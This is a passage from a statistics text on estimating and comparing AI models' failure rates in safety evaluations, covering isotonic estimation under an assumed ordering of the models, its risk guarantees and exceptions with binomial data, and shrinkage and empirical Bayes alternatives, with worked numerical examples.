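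The isotonic estimate for the model believed safest can thus never be higher than its raw failure rate, whatever the data and whether or not the belief is true. If model 1 had failed six times instead of never, the first four models would form one block with 15 failures in 160 runs, and model 1's estimate would be 9.4%, well below its raw rate of 15%. The estimate is lower because the supposedly worse models failed less often, which is also evidence that the assumed order may be wrong. Even when the order is right, the estimate for model 1 is biased downwards, because the raw rate is unbiased and the isotonic estimate is sometimes lower and never higher. An evaluator deciding whether to release model 1 should worry most about underestimating its failure rate.

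### Unequal numbers of runs

When sample sizes differ, a block's pooled rate is still its total failures divided by its total runs, not the plain average of its models' rates. Van Eeden's 1956 paper has an example with four samples, here read as failure counts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures / runs | 4 / 10 | 3 / 5 | 10 / 30 | 8 / 15 |
| Raw rate | 40% | 60% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
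| Isotonic estimate | 37.8% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 53.3% |

Models 2 and 3 are out of order, so the method pools them, which gives 13 failures in 35 runs, or 37.1%. This is below model 1's 40%, so the method adds model 1 to the block, which then has 17 failures in 45 runs, or 37.8%. Pooling changes the estimate for model 2, which has only five runs, by 22 percentage points, and the estimate for model 3, which has 30, by less than five.

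Ignoring the sample sizes would change which models are in the block as well as the estimates. The plain average of 60% and 33.3% is 46.7%, which is above model 1's rate, so model 1 would stay outside the block and keep its 40%.

The weighting matters when an evaluator compares a new model with a much-tested predecessor. If the new model fails in 4 of 40 runs and the old one in 20 of 400, but the new one is assumed to be safer, both get an estimate of 24/440, or 5.5%. The new model's estimate drops from 10%, mostly because of the old model's test results.

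### Partial orders

With a partial order, a model can have several neighbours, and pooling the wrong pair can give the wrong answer. For example, four models might each be run 40 times, with 5 failures for the new model with a filter (model 1), 1 for the new model without it (model 2), 4 for the old model with it (model 3), and 9 for the old model without it (model 4). The known order is p1 ≤ p2 ≤ p4 and p1 ≤ p3 ≤ p4, so model 1's count is too high relative to both model 2's and model 3's. Pooling models 1 and 2 gives 3 failures each, which is below model 3's count of 4, so the estimate is 3, 3, 4 and 9. Pooling models 1 and 3 first would give 4.5 each, which is above model 2's count, so model 2 would have to join them, leaving all three at 3.33. The first estimate is correct because its squared distance from the data is 8, compared with 8.67 for the second.

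Van Eeden's 1956 method avoids this mistake by leaving out one inequality at a time and solving the easier problem that remains. If the solution satisfies the missing inequality, it is the final answer. If not, the two models in that inequality must have equal estimates, and the evaluator pools them. In the example, leaving out p1 ≤ p3 gives 3, 3, 4 and 9, which satisfy the missing inequality and are therefore the final estimates. Leaving out p1 ≤ p2 instead gives 4.5 for model 1 and 1 for model 2, which violates the missing inequality, so the evaluator pools models 1 and 2.

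Brunk's version of the min-max formula covers partial orders directly. It uses upper sets and lower sets of models. If a model is in an upper set, so is every model known to fail at least as often. If a model is in a lower set, so is every model known to fail no more often. To estimate the rate for model i, the formula considers every pair of an upper set and a lower set that both include i, and pools the models that are in both sets. It finds the lowest pooled rate for each upper set, and the estimate is the highest of these lowest rates. With a simple order, the models in both sets are a run of neighbours from r to s, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

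The number of such sets can grow very quickly. A tree order with one baseline below 20 variants has over a million upper sets, because any selection of the variants counts as one. Software therefore usually solves a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear inequalities. *Isotone Optimization in R* (De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) describes an active-set method for this. The method treats some of the inequalities as equalities and solves the resulting problem. If the solution violates another inequality, the method makes that one an equality too, and if relaxing an equality would improve the fit, the method turns it back into an inequality. The accompanying package for the statistical language R, *Active Set and Generalized PAVA for Isotone Optimization* (Mair, De Leeuw and Hornik, 2025), accepts any partial order.

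A weaker order usually changes the raw rates less. If the evaluator of the five models assumed only that model 1 fails no more often than any of the others, the raw rates would already satisfy the order, so none of them would change.

### Flat blocks and estimates of zero

The isotonic estimate gives models 2, 3 and 4 the same rate of 7.5%, but this is not evidence that their true rates are equal. Their raw rates tended to run against the assumed order, and the constraint allows them to be tied but not reversed. Such ties are common when the true rates are close together. If five models have identical true rates and equal numbers of runs, the estimate contains on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3, distinct values, ignoring chance ties in the raw data. The estimate can also jump sharply between blocks, here from 7.5% for model 4 to 20% for model 5. Methods that combine the order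 with shrinkage can give smoother results.

Model 1's estimate remains exactly 0% however often the other models fail, because the estimate for the model believed safest can't exceed its raw rate. A model later in the order can have no failures and still get an estimate above 0%. If model 1 had failed once and model 4, believed to be among the worst, had never failed, model 4 would have joined models 2 and 3 in a block with 8 failures in 120 runs, and its estimate would have been 6.7%. Zero failures in 40 runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to 7.2%, so an evaluator who reports model 1's 0% should also report that upper limit.

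## When the order-restricted estimate beats the raw rates

If the assumed order is true, the isotonic estimate is at least as close to the true failure rates as the raw rates are, measured by total squared error with each model weighted by its number of runs. This holds in every sample, whatever the distribution of the data. For an individual model, the isotonic estimate can still be further from the true rate than the raw rate is. How much the total error falls depends on how far apart the true rates are.

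### Why the total error cannot rise

The proof compares the raw rates xᵢ, the isotonic rates q̂ᵢ and the true rates pᵢ. If two sets of rates respect the order, so does any weighted average of them, which is what it means for the allowed sets to be convex. Every point on the straight line from the isotonic rates to the true rates is therefore allowed. Moving a fraction t along that line changes the weighted squared distance from the raw rates by

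−2t Σ nᵢ(xᵢ − q̂ᵢ)(pᵢ − q̂ᵢ) + t² Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − q̂ᵢ)²

When t is small, the first term decides the sign. If its sum were positive, a small step would lead to allowed rates closer to the raw rates than the isotonic ones, but the isotonic rates are already the closest. Therefore

Σ nᵢ(xᵢ − q̂ᵢ)(pᵢ − q̂ᵢ) ≤ 0

This is the inequality that van Eeden extended from the binomial case in 1957. To use it, write each raw error xᵢ − pᵢ as (xᵢ − q̂ᵢ) + (q̂ᵢ − pᵢ), then square and sum. The inequality fixes the sign of the cross term, which leaves

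Σ nᵢ(q̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² ≤ Σ nᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ)² − Σ nᵢ(xᵢ − q̂ᵢ)²

The weighted error falls by at least the squared distance that the estimate moved. The argument uses only convexity, so it also applies to partial orders and doesn't require independent runs.

In the five-model example, pooling lowers model 2's rate by 5 percentage points and raises model 4's by 5. If the order is true, this reduces the total squared error by at least 50 squared percentage points. For example, if the true rates are 5%, 12%, 13%, 14% and 20%, the total falls from 187.75 to 117.75, a drop of 70. But model 2's raw rate of 12.5% happened to be almost exact, and pooling raises its squared error from 0.25 to 20.25. The guarantee still holds because model 4's squared error falls by more than model 2's rises.

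The guarantee also doesn't cover the unweighted total squared error when sample sizes differ. In the earlier example, a new model with 4 failures in 40 runs and its predecessor with 20 in 400 both get an estimate of 5.5%. If both true rates are 10%, the weighted error falls, as guaranteed, but the unweighted total rises from 25 to 41.3 squared percentage points. It rises because the new model's raw rate was exactly right, and its estimate moved further from the raw rate than the predecessor's did.

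Even the expected unweighted total squared error can rise. With 400 runs of model 1, 40 runs of model 2 and a true failure rate of 0.1% for both, it rises by 2.3%, according to an exact binomial calculation. An evaluator who cares equally about every model can fit the isotonic rates with equal weights, and the guarantee then applies to the unweighted total. But a raw rate from 40 runs then influences the pooled value as much as one from 400.

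### The gain for two models

For two models with normal errors, the risk has an exact formula. Suppose the raw rates are independent and normal, each with standard error σ, and p1 ≤ p2. Let m be the average of the two raw rates and D = x2 − x1 their difference. The isotonic estimate keeps m and replaces D with zero if it is negative. Since each estimate is the average plus or minus half the difference, the total squared error is

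2(m − (p1 + p2)/2)² + ½(max(D, 0) − (p2 − p1))²

The average has variance σ²/2, so the first part contributes σ² to the risk. For the second part, let d be the true gap in units of the standard error of the difference:

d = (p2 − p1) / (σ√2)

Then D = σ√2(d + Z), where Z is a standard normal variable. If Z is at least −d, the raw rates are in order and the error in the difference is σ√2 Z. Otherwise the estimated difference is zero and the error is −σ√2 d. Half the expected squared error is therefore

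σ²[E(Z²; Z ≥ −d) + d² P(Z < −d)]

where the first term counts Z² only when Z ≥ −d. Integration by parts turns that term into Φ(d) − dφ(d), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(d) the probability that Z is below d. Adding the two parts gives

total risk = σ²[1 + Φ(d) − dφ(d) + d²Φ(−d)]

The raw rates have a total risk of 2σ² at every d.

| True gap d | Chance that the raw rates are out of order | Total risk with the order | Saving |
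|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50σ² | 25% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.59σ² | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.76σ² | 12% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.96σ² | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.00σ² | 0.1% |

The order is most useful when the models are so similar that the data can't rank them. Once the true gap is two standard errors, the raw rates almost always come out in the right order by themselves, and the constraint rarely changes anything. (A negative d in the same formula gives the cost of a wrong order.)

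For true rates of 5% and 10% and 40 runs of each model, d is 0.85, and the formula gives a 14.5% reduction in total risk. The formula assumes normal errors with equal variances, and the real errors are non-normal with unequal variances, but an exact binomial calculation gives nearly the same answer. Total risk falls by 13.5%, from 34.4 to 29.7 squared percentage points, which is about what six extra runs of each model would achieve. Model 1's risk falls from 11.9 to 9.7 and model 2's from 22.5 to 20.0. With 280 runs of each model, d would be 2.26 and the formula would give a reduction of only 1%.

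### Several models with the same true rate

The saving grows with the number of models. Soloff, Guntuboyina and Pitman (2018), in *Distribution-free properties of isotonic regression*, proved that when k models have the same true rate and their raw rates have independent errors with the same distribution and variance σ², the total risk of the isotonic estimate is exactly

σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k)

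Amelunxen and colleagues showed this for normal errors in 2014, using the geometry of the cone formed by all ordered lists. The newer proof does not assume a particular distribution shape. Binomial raw rates meet its conditions whenever the models have the same true rate and the same number of runs, so the formula is exact for them, even with one run per model.

The proof uses running averages, which are the pooled rates of model 1 alone, of models 1 and 2, of models 1 to 3, and so on. By the min-max formula, the isotonic estimate for model 1 is the smallest of these averages. Soloff and colleagues showed that the estimate for model j has the same distribution as the jth smallest average, for every j up to k. Sorting the averages doesn't change the sum of their squared errors. The average of j raw rates has variance σ²/j, and adding these variances for j from 1 to k gives the formula.

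| Models | Raw rates | Isotonic estimate | Share of raw risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2σ² | 1.50σ² | 75% |
| 3 | 3σ² | 1.83σ² | 61% |
| 5 | 5σ² | 2.28σ² | 46% |
| 10 | 10σ² | 2.93σ² | 29% |
| 20 | 20σ² | 3.60σ² | 18% |

When five models have the same failure rate, 40 runs per model with the order known give the same total risk as about 88 runs per model without it. If the evaluator knew that the rates were equal, pooling all the runs would reduce the total risk to σ². Knowing only the order achieves most of that reduction.

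Testing all the models on the same tasks reduces this gain. A batch of unusually hard tasks raises every raw rate together, and no ordering constraint can detect a shared error. If every pair of raw rates has correlation ρ, Soloff and colleagues give the total risk as σ²[ρk + (1 − ρ)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k)]. For five models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 3.64σ², so the saving drops from 54% to 27%. (Shared tasks have the advantage of making the differences between models more accurate.)

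Models in a real family rarely all have the same failure rate, but groups of them may. In that case, the isotonic estimate's total risk is at most what it would be if the evaluator knew the groups and fitted the estimate separately within each one. Suppose five models have true rates of 2%, 2%, 2%, 10% and 10%, with 40 independent runs each. Each raw rate has a variance of 4.9 squared percentage points in the first group and 22.5 in the second, for a total risk of 59.7. The upper limit for the isotonic estimate is 1.83 × 4.9 + 1.5 × 22.5, or 42.7, so using the order reduces the total risk by at least 28%. When all the true rates differ, every group has one model and the limit equals the raw rates' total risk. The isotonic estimate's risk approaches its limit as the standard errors become small compared with the gaps between the groups' true rates.

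The number of distinct values in the isotonic estimate roughly indicates how much it improves on the raw rates. Meyer and Woodroofe proved in 2000 that, for normal errors with equal variance σ², the total risk is at most σ² times the expected number of distinct values. The isotonic estimate for the five-model example has three distinct values (0%, 7.5% and 20%), which suggests that its total risk is at most about three fifths that of the raw rates. This is only a guide, because the number of distinct values varies from sample to sample and binomial variances are not equal.

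### Growth rates for many models

When the number of models is large, the total risk depends on how the true rates are spread over their range. Suppose k true rates rise evenly from p1 to pk, a range of V = pk − p1. Averaging the raw rates of m neighbouring models reduces the variance from σ² to σ²/m, but the true rates of those models differ by about mV/k, which adds a squared bias of order (mV/k)². The two terms balance when m is about (σk/V)^(2/3), which gives a risk per model of order σ^(4/3)(V/k)^(2/3). Eight times as many models over the same range would reduce the risk per model by a factor of four.

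An evaluator who chose m this way would need to know V. Isotonic estimation gets the same growth rate without it, because the data determine the blocks. Zhang (2002), in *Risk Bounds in Isotonic Regression*, proved this for independent errors with bounded variance, a condition binomial data always meet. For many models with equal error variance, the worst root-mean-square error under his results is between 0.64 and 2.75 times σ^(2/3)(V/k)^(1/3). The upper constant is too loose for small families. With five models, a standard error of 4.7 percentage points and a range of 18 points, it gives a limit of nearly 12 points, well above the error of the raw rates.

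If all the true rates are equal, the risk per model falls faster, in proportion to (log k)/k. Zhang obtained this rate for large k, and the harmonic sum now gives the exact value. Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen (2013), in *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems*, connected the two cases. They showed that the estimate achieves a whole range of rates between these two, depending on how closely a staircase with few steps can match the true rates. For true rates with exactly j distinct levels, Soloff and colleagues give a limit on the total risk of

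jσ² ln(ek/j)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. Twenty models that form two groups have a total risk of at most 6.6σ², compared with 20σ² for the raw rates. The evaluator doesn't need to know that there are two groups or which models belong to them.

Few evaluators can justify a complete ranking of twenty or more models. These results are more useful for a single model tested at many settings, such as increasing levels of attack effort, with separate runs at each level.

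### Whether every model gains

An evaluator deciding about one model needs to know the risk of that model's own estimate. If two models have normal errors with equal variance, their estimates have equal risk, because reversing the sign of both raw rates and exchanging the models turns the problem for model 1 into the problem for model 2. Each estimate therefore gets half the reduction in total risk. When the true rates are equal, for example, each has a risk of 0.75σ².

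Lee (1981), in *The Quadratic Loss of Isotonic Regression Under Normality*, proved that the order-restricted estimate has lower expected squared error than the raw rate for every model, for any number of models in a simple order, provided the raw rates are independent and normal. The unweighted total of these errors therefore falls too, even with unequal sample sizes. Kelly (1989), in *Stochastic Reduction of Loss in Estimating Normal Means by Isotonic Regression*, strengthened this result by showing that the absolute error of each estimate is stochastically smaller than that of the raw rate, meaning it is no more likely to exceed any given size. Every model's estimate therefore improves under any loss that grows with the absolute error, not just squared error. An evaluator who only cares about avoiding errors of more than 5 percentage points would also benefit.

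The order improves some models' estimates more than others. With three models, equal true rates and normal errors with the same variance σ², the middle model's risk falls to 0.44σ², while the risk of each outer model falls only to 0.70σ². The order can correct the middle model's estimate in either direction, but each outer model's estimate in only one. In this example, the order therefore helps least with the models believed safest and most dangerous, which usually interest evaluators most. For large families, Zhang likewise found extra error near the ends of the ranking, and also near large jumps in the true rates.

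Under a tree order, the isotonic estimate of the baseline model's failure rate can be less accurate than its raw rate, even when the data are normal. Lee (1988), in *Quadratic Loss of Order Restricted Estimators for Treatment Means with a Control*, showed that the isotonic estimate has a higher expected squared error when it uses sample-size weights and there are enough variants. If the baseline is believed to fail least, its isotonic estimate is the lowest rate that can be obtained by pooling its data with those of any selection of variants. With more variants, it is more likely that some have very low raw rates by chance, and these pull the baseline's estimate down.

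With 30 variants, the isotonic estimate of the baseline's rate can have a higher risk than the raw rate. Suppose all the true rates equal the baseline's and all the raw rates are normal with standard error σ. The lowest of the 30 variants' raw rates is then on average 2.04σ below the truth. Pooling the baseline with that variant alone gives an estimate that is on average 1.02σ too low, and the isotonic estimate can't be higher than this pooled value. Its squared bias is therefore at least 1.04σ², which is more than the raw rate's total risk of σ².

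The total risk still falls in this example, because the variants' estimates improve more than the baseline's worsens. Lee also gives conditions under which the estimates for the baseline and all the variants improve. But an evaluator who compares a safety-trained model with dozens of adaptations, and mainly wants to know the safety-trained model's failure rate, may do better to report its raw rate.

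### Binomial data and rare failures

Lee's result for simple orders doesn't carry over to binomial data. The smallest possible example has two models with one run each, both with a true failure rate of 10%:

| Outcome | Probability | Raw rates | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fails | 0.81 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Only model 2 fails | 0.09 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Only model 1 fails | 0.09 | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
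| Both fail | 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The raw rates have a risk of 0.09 for each model, or 0.18 in total. The isotonic estimate differs from the raw rates only when model 1 fails and model 2 doesn't. In that case, model 1's squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.16, but model 2's rises from 0.01 to 0.16. This case has probability 0.09, so model 1's risk falls to 0.0315 and model 2's rises to 0.1035. The total risk falls by 25% to 0.135, which matches the harmonic formula exactly.

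The order restriction makes model 2's estimate worse because errors are lopsided when failures are rare. Most samples contain no failures and give an estimate slightly too low, while a few contain a failure and give one far too high. When the raw rates are out of order, it is usually because model 1 happened to fail in its sample. Pooling then reduces a large error for model 1 but raises model 2's estimate from close to the truth to much too high.

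This can also happen with 40 runs per model if failures are rare enough. Exact binomial calculations for two models with equal true rates give the following changes in risk:

| Runs per model | True rate of both models | Change for model 1 | Change for model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −65% | +15% |
| 40 | 0.5% | −60% | +10% |
| 40 | 1% | −51% | +1% |
| 40 | 2.5% | −40% | −10% |
| 40 | 10% | −31% | −19% |
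| Normal errors | any | −25% | −25% |

The order-restricted estimate lowers the total risk by 25% in every row, but the change for each model depends on the expected number of failures. At a true rate of 1%, each model averages 0.4 failures in 40 runs, and the risk for model 2 rises slightly. At 2.5%, each model averages one failure, and the risk falls for both. Evaluators who test for rare and severe failures are often in the range where the risk for model 2 rises.

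The pattern reverses when failure rates are near 100%, as when a strong attacker breaks almost every model. Successes are then rare, and the order-restricted estimate can be worse than the raw rate for model 1. With one run per model and true failure rates of 90%, model 1's risk rises from 0.09 with the raw rate to 0.1035 with the order-restricted estimate.

Exceptions also occur with continuous distributions. *Some Unified Results on Isotonic Regression Estimators of Order Restricted Parameters* (Garg and Misra, 2022) shows through simulations of two ordered quantities that an isotonic estimate based on the best standard estimators doesn't always beat them when estimating a single quantity. The paper also gives conditions on the weights under which the isotonic estimate does beat them.

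Model 1's isotonic estimate is still biased downward when its expected squared error is lower than the raw rate's. With true rates of 5% and 10% and 40 runs per model, the isotonic estimates average 4.7% and 10.3%. Squared error weights underestimates and overestimates equally, so a lower expected squared error doesn't remove the problem this bias creates for a release decision.

### Inadmissible estimates

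An evaluator can defend the two raw rates as admissible only when the order of the true rates is unknown. Katz (1963), in *Estimating Ordered Probabilities*, studied two binomial probabilities known to satisfy p1 ≤ p2, with the same number of runs for each. He proved that any estimates that sometimes come out in the wrong order, as raw rates can, are inadmissible under squared error and a range of similar losses.

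For squared error, the projection argument shows why. Suppose some method gives estimates T1 and T2, with T1 higher than T2 by an amount G. Replacing both with their average lowers the total squared error by

G²/2 + G(p2 − p1)

This is positive for every pair of true rates that fits the order. The argument doesn't depend on how the evaluator obtained T1 and T2, so it also applies to Bayesian estimates that use a separate uniform prior for each model. An evaluator who is certain of the order and wants a low total error should therefore not use estimates that contradict that order. The error for an individual model can still increase, as the example with one run each shows.

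The isotonic estimate is usually inadmissible too. Sackrowitz and Strawderman (1974), in *On the Admissibility of the M.L.E. for Ordered Binomial Parameters*, found that it is inadmissible whenever the total number of runs over all models is 7 or more, except in two special cases. According to van Eeden's history of the subject, the exceptions are two models of which at least one has a single run, and three models of which the first and last have a single run each. With six runs or fewer in total, the estimate is always admissible, so no estimator dominates it in the example with one run each, even though it raises model 2's risk. Almost any real evaluation has far more runs than that, and the five-model example has 200.

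The weakness comes from the ties. Admissible estimators are closely related to Bayesian ones, which average over all the rates that remain plausible after seeing the data. Suppose two models have 40 runs each and fail 5 and 3 times. The isotonic estimate gives both 10%. A Bayesian who accepts p1 ≤ p2 can arrive at two equal averages only by being certain that the rates are equal. These counts rule out no rates strictly between 0 and 1, so the Bayesian must have been certain of this before the test, at least for all such rates. The same belief would then produce a tie after 3 and 5 failures. But the isotonic estimate for that sample is 7.5% and 12.5%, so it can't come from any single prior. (The full proof of inadmissibility must also deal with limits and sequences of Bayesian rules.)

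The isotonic estimate's inadmissibility doesn't show how much it can be improved. Van Eeden notes that Sackrowitz published estimators in 1982 that dominate it for ordered binomial rates, and that all the known improvements of this kind seem to be inadmissible too. Combining the order with shrinkage can also improve on the isotonic estimate. Even without these improvements, it has lower total risk than the raw rates whenever the order is true, each model has the same number of runs, and there is some chance that the raw rates contradict the order.

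## Shrinkage towards a common rate without using the order

An evaluator who doesn't know the order of the models can still shrink their estimated failure rates towards a common value, such as the average over all the models tested. How well this works depends on how similar the models are. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that some shrinkage lowers the total risk for three or more normal means, whatever their true values, but there is no such guarantee for failure counts.

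### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose the raw values x1, ..., xk are independent and normal, with unknown means p1, ..., pk and the same known standard error σ. If there are only one or two means, the raw values are admissible. If there are three or more, they aren't, and in 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple estimator that dominates them. It uses a target t, chosen before seeing the data:

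Tᵢ = t + (1 − (k − 2)σ²/S)(xᵢ − t), where S = Σ(xᵢ − t)²

The raw values barely move when they lie far from the target, because S is then large, but they move most of the way to it when they lie close. The total risk is 2σ² if all the true values equal the target. As the true values move away from the target, the total risk rises towards kσ², the total risk of the raw values, but always stays below it.

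Evaluators rarely have a good target in advance. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, use the average of the raw values instead, following a suggestion by Dennis Lindley. The data must now supply the target as well, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 in the formula, and the method needs at least four models. The total risk is then at most

σ²[k − (k − 3)²/(k − 3 + D/σ²)]

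where D is the sum of squared distances of the true values from their own average. The table gives this limit, and the saving it implies, for families with different spreads.

| Standard deviation of the true values | Five models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00σ² (40% saved) | 3.00σ² (85% saved) |
| σ | 4.43σ² (11% saved) | 12.19σ² (39% saved) |
| 2σ | 4.82σ² (4% saved) | 17.02σ² (15% saved) |

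With five models, shrinkage gives a large gain only if their true values are very close together. Even when the values are equal, using the known order does better, with a total risk of 2.28σ². For twenty models whose true values are equal, shrinkage has the lower total risk, at 3.00σ² compared with 3.60σ² for using the order.

The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. If S is very small, the factor in front of (xᵢ − t) becomes negative and pushes each value past the target. Setting negative factors to zero lowers the risk further, for example from 3.00σ² to 2.47σ² for five equal means.

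### Why moving the values together helps

Noise makes the raw values more spread out than the true ones. On average, S equals Σ(pᵢ − t)² + kσ², so it exceeds the true spread by kσ². Suppose the evaluator multiplies every deviation from the target by the same constant c. The total risk is

c²kσ² + (1 − c)² Σ(pᵢ − t)²

The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. Their sum is smallest when c = 1 − kσ²/(kσ² + Σ(pᵢ − t)²), which is always below 1. The denominator is unknown, but S estimates it. Substituting S gives the James–Stein formula, except with k instead of k − 2. The smaller constant is needed because 1/S is on average larger than the reciprocal of S's mean, so using k would shrink the estimates too much.

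Their proof shows why the number of means matters. For a general constant b in place of k − 2, the total risk is

σ²[k − (2(k − 2)b − b²) × E(1/(k − 2 + 2K))]

where K is a Poisson variable whose mean grows with the distance between the true values and the target. The risk is below kσ² for any b between 0 and 2(k − 2), and lowest at b = k − 2. With two means, that range is empty.

Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) give a geometric reason. They treat the k raw values as a single point in k-dimensional space and draw the sphere whose diameter runs from the target to the true point. If the raw point is outside this sphere, a small enough step towards the target brings it closer to the truth. The raw point is outside more than half the time. With one mean, the sphere is the interval between the target and the truth, and if these are far apart, the raw value falls inside it almost half the time. With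 many means, most of the error is at right angles to the line between the target and the truth, and under suitable conditions the chance that the raw point is outside approaches 1.

The result doesn't depend closely on the assumptions above. James and Stein extended it to an unknown variance estimated from separate data, and to losses that grow more slowly than squared error. They also stated a version for data that aren't normal, in which the amount of shrinkage has an upper limit proportional to the smallest variance among the raw values. But the variance of a raw failure rate, p(1 − p)/n, falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so if every rate is possible, the limit allows no shrinkage.

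### Why the guarantee fails for failure counts

Gutmann (1982) proved in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space* that if each of several problems has only finitely many possible outcomes, and the estimator for each problem is admissible on its own, then the estimators remain admissible when their losses are added together. A model tested 40 times can have only 41 different failure counts, and its raw rate is admissible when its true rate could be anything between 0 and 1. The raw rates of several models are therefore admissible together, however many models there are, so any shrinkage rule has a higher total risk than the raw rates for some combination of true rates.

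Two simple cases help explain why no rule dominates the raw rates. If every model's true rate is 0% or 100%, the raw rates are exactly right, so a dominating rule would have to give the same estimates whenever each model has only failures or only successes. If one model's rate is strictly between 0% and 100% and the others stay at 0% or 100%, the total risk of the raw rates is that one model's risk. A dominating rule would have to do at least as well at every value of that model's rate, and only the raw rates do, because the raw rate is admissible for a single model. The rule could therefore differ from the raw rates only in samples where at least two models have both failures and successes, and Gutmann's theorem excludes a gain there too.

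Shrinkage can add a lot of error even without such extreme rates. If four models never fail and a fifth fails 20% of the time, with 40 runs each, the raw rates have a total risk of 40 squared percentage points. Moving every raw rate 28% of the way to the average increases the total risk to 49.7, because failures by the fifth model raise four estimates that were already correct.

A true order lowers the total risk because it excludes many combinations of rates, whereas Gutmann's theorem assumes that all of them are possible. The isotonic estimate also leaves a sample unchanged if its raw rates are already in order, so it does no harm in this example if the fifth model is believed to fail most. Knowing that the models are similar is vaguer information, because it makes some combinations of rates unlikely without excluding any.

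Shrinkage can lower risk when the true rates are reasonably close, or lower the average risk over a population of models. The next table gives the risks for five models with true rates between 5% and 20% and 40 runs each. The rule again moves every raw rate 28% of the way to the observed average. Risks are in squared percentage points, rounded.

| True rate | Raw rate: risk | After shrinkage: risk | After shrinkage: bias |
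|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.9 | 12.3 | +2.2 points |
| 12% | 26.4 | 16.3 | +0.2 points |
| 13% | 28.3 | 17.4 | −0.1 points |
| 14% | 30.1 | 18.6 | −0.3 points |
| 20% | 40.0 | 28.5 | −2.0 points |
| Total | 136.7 | 93.0 | |

Shrinkage reduces the total risk by 32%, but it does not reduce the risk for the safest model. On average, it overestimates that model's failure rate, whereas the isotonic estimate for the model believed safest is too low. Shrinkage also makes the most dangerous model look safer than it is.

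### Empirical Bayes for the five-model example

An evaluator can use empirical Bayes methods to choose the amount of shrinkage from the data. As Efron explains, these methods typically treat the unknown quantities, here the true failure rates, as independent draws from a hidden prior distribution, which the investigator estimates from the same data. A normal prior with normal errors leads to the James–Stein estimator. For binomial failure counts, the usual prior is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and gives the beta-binomial model.

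A beta prior with mean μ acts like M imaginary runs, of which a share μ failed. The estimate for a model with a failures in n runs is

(a + Mμ)/(n + M)

This equals the raw rate with weight n/(n + M) plus the prior mean with weight M/(n + M). The evaluator has to estimate μ and M. For the five models with 0, 5, 3, 1 and 8 failures in 40 runs each, the calculation is as follows:

1. The prior mean μ is the overall failure rate, 17/200, or 8.5%.
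2. The raw rates have a variance of 64.4 squared percentage points, dividing the sum of squares by four because the mean comes from the same data.
3. If all five models had a true rate of 8.5%, sampling noise alone would produce a variance of μ(1 − μ)/40, or 19.4.
4. Under the beta-binomial model, the expected variance is larger than this by a factor of 1 + 39/(M + 1). The observed factor is 3.31, which gives M of about 16.
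5. The weight on the mean is M/(40 + M), or about 0.28.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Empirical Bayes | 2.4% | 11.4% | 7.8% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| Isotonic | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 20% |

Shrinkage gives model 1 a more believable estimate than 0%. But the estimates still contradict the assumed order, because model 2's is higher than model 3's, which is higher than model 4's. When all models have the same number of runs, every raw rate moves the same fraction of the way to the same value, so shrinkage can't change their ranking.

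Shrinkage can change the order of the estimates when sample sizes are unequal. Efron and Morris estimated how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador, compared with the rate predicted from the ages of the people tested. The city with the highest raw value was 29% above the prediction, with a standard error of 30 points, and the next was 21% above it, with a standard error of 4 points. After shrinkage, the first was 3.5% above and the second 19.2%. Such changes depend on how much data each estimate has, so they don't necessarily bring models closer to the order an evaluator believes is correct.

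If the prior is right, shrinkage reduces the average risk over the population by a fraction equal to the weight on the mean, here 28%. With five models, however, the weight is very uncertain. If we treat the raw rates as roughly normal, a 95% interval for the weight runs from about 0.01 to 0.84, and model 1's estimate would range from 0.1% to 7.1% accordingly. The method above also tends to shrink too much in small families. For normal data with five models, the corresponding estimate of the weight is on average twice as large as it should be. Using the constant k − 3 corrects for this and would give a weight of 0.15 in the example.

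A full hierarchical Bayesian model accounts for this uncertainty by giving μ and M their own prior distributions and averaging over the values that are plausible given the data. With few AI models, those priors can strongly affect the result.

### One unusual model

Shrinkage makes an unusual model's estimate less accurate by pulling it towards a common rate that doesn't describe that model. If four models have a true rate of 5% and a fifth has 30%, a beta prior with the same mean and variance as those rates gives the common rate a weight of 0.17, and the fifth model's estimate averages 26.7%. With nineteen models at 5% and one at 30%, the rates are more uniform, so the weight rises to 0.32 and the unusual model's estimate averages only 22.4%.

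This matters most when the exception is a new and more dangerous model. In AISI's supply-chain tests, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved far more often than its two predecessors, so shrinking its estimated rate towards theirs would have made it look safer than its own results did. The effect would be small with about 500 runs, but might not be with 40.

Efron and Morris tested shrinkage on baseball data similar in size to an AI evaluation. They took 18 players who had each batted 45 times in the 1970 season and predicted each player's batting average, the proportion of attempts that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. They transformed the averages so that the binomial errors were nearly normal with a standard error of 1, then moved each one 79% of the way to the group average. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players.

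One of the three estimates that got worse was for Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was known to be exceptional. He had hit 40.0% of the time so far, and shrinkage lowered this to 29.0%. His average for the rest of the season was 34.6%. Efron and Morris warn that shrinkage can raise the risk for one member of a family of k to about k/4 times the risk of its raw value, even though it lowers the total risk.

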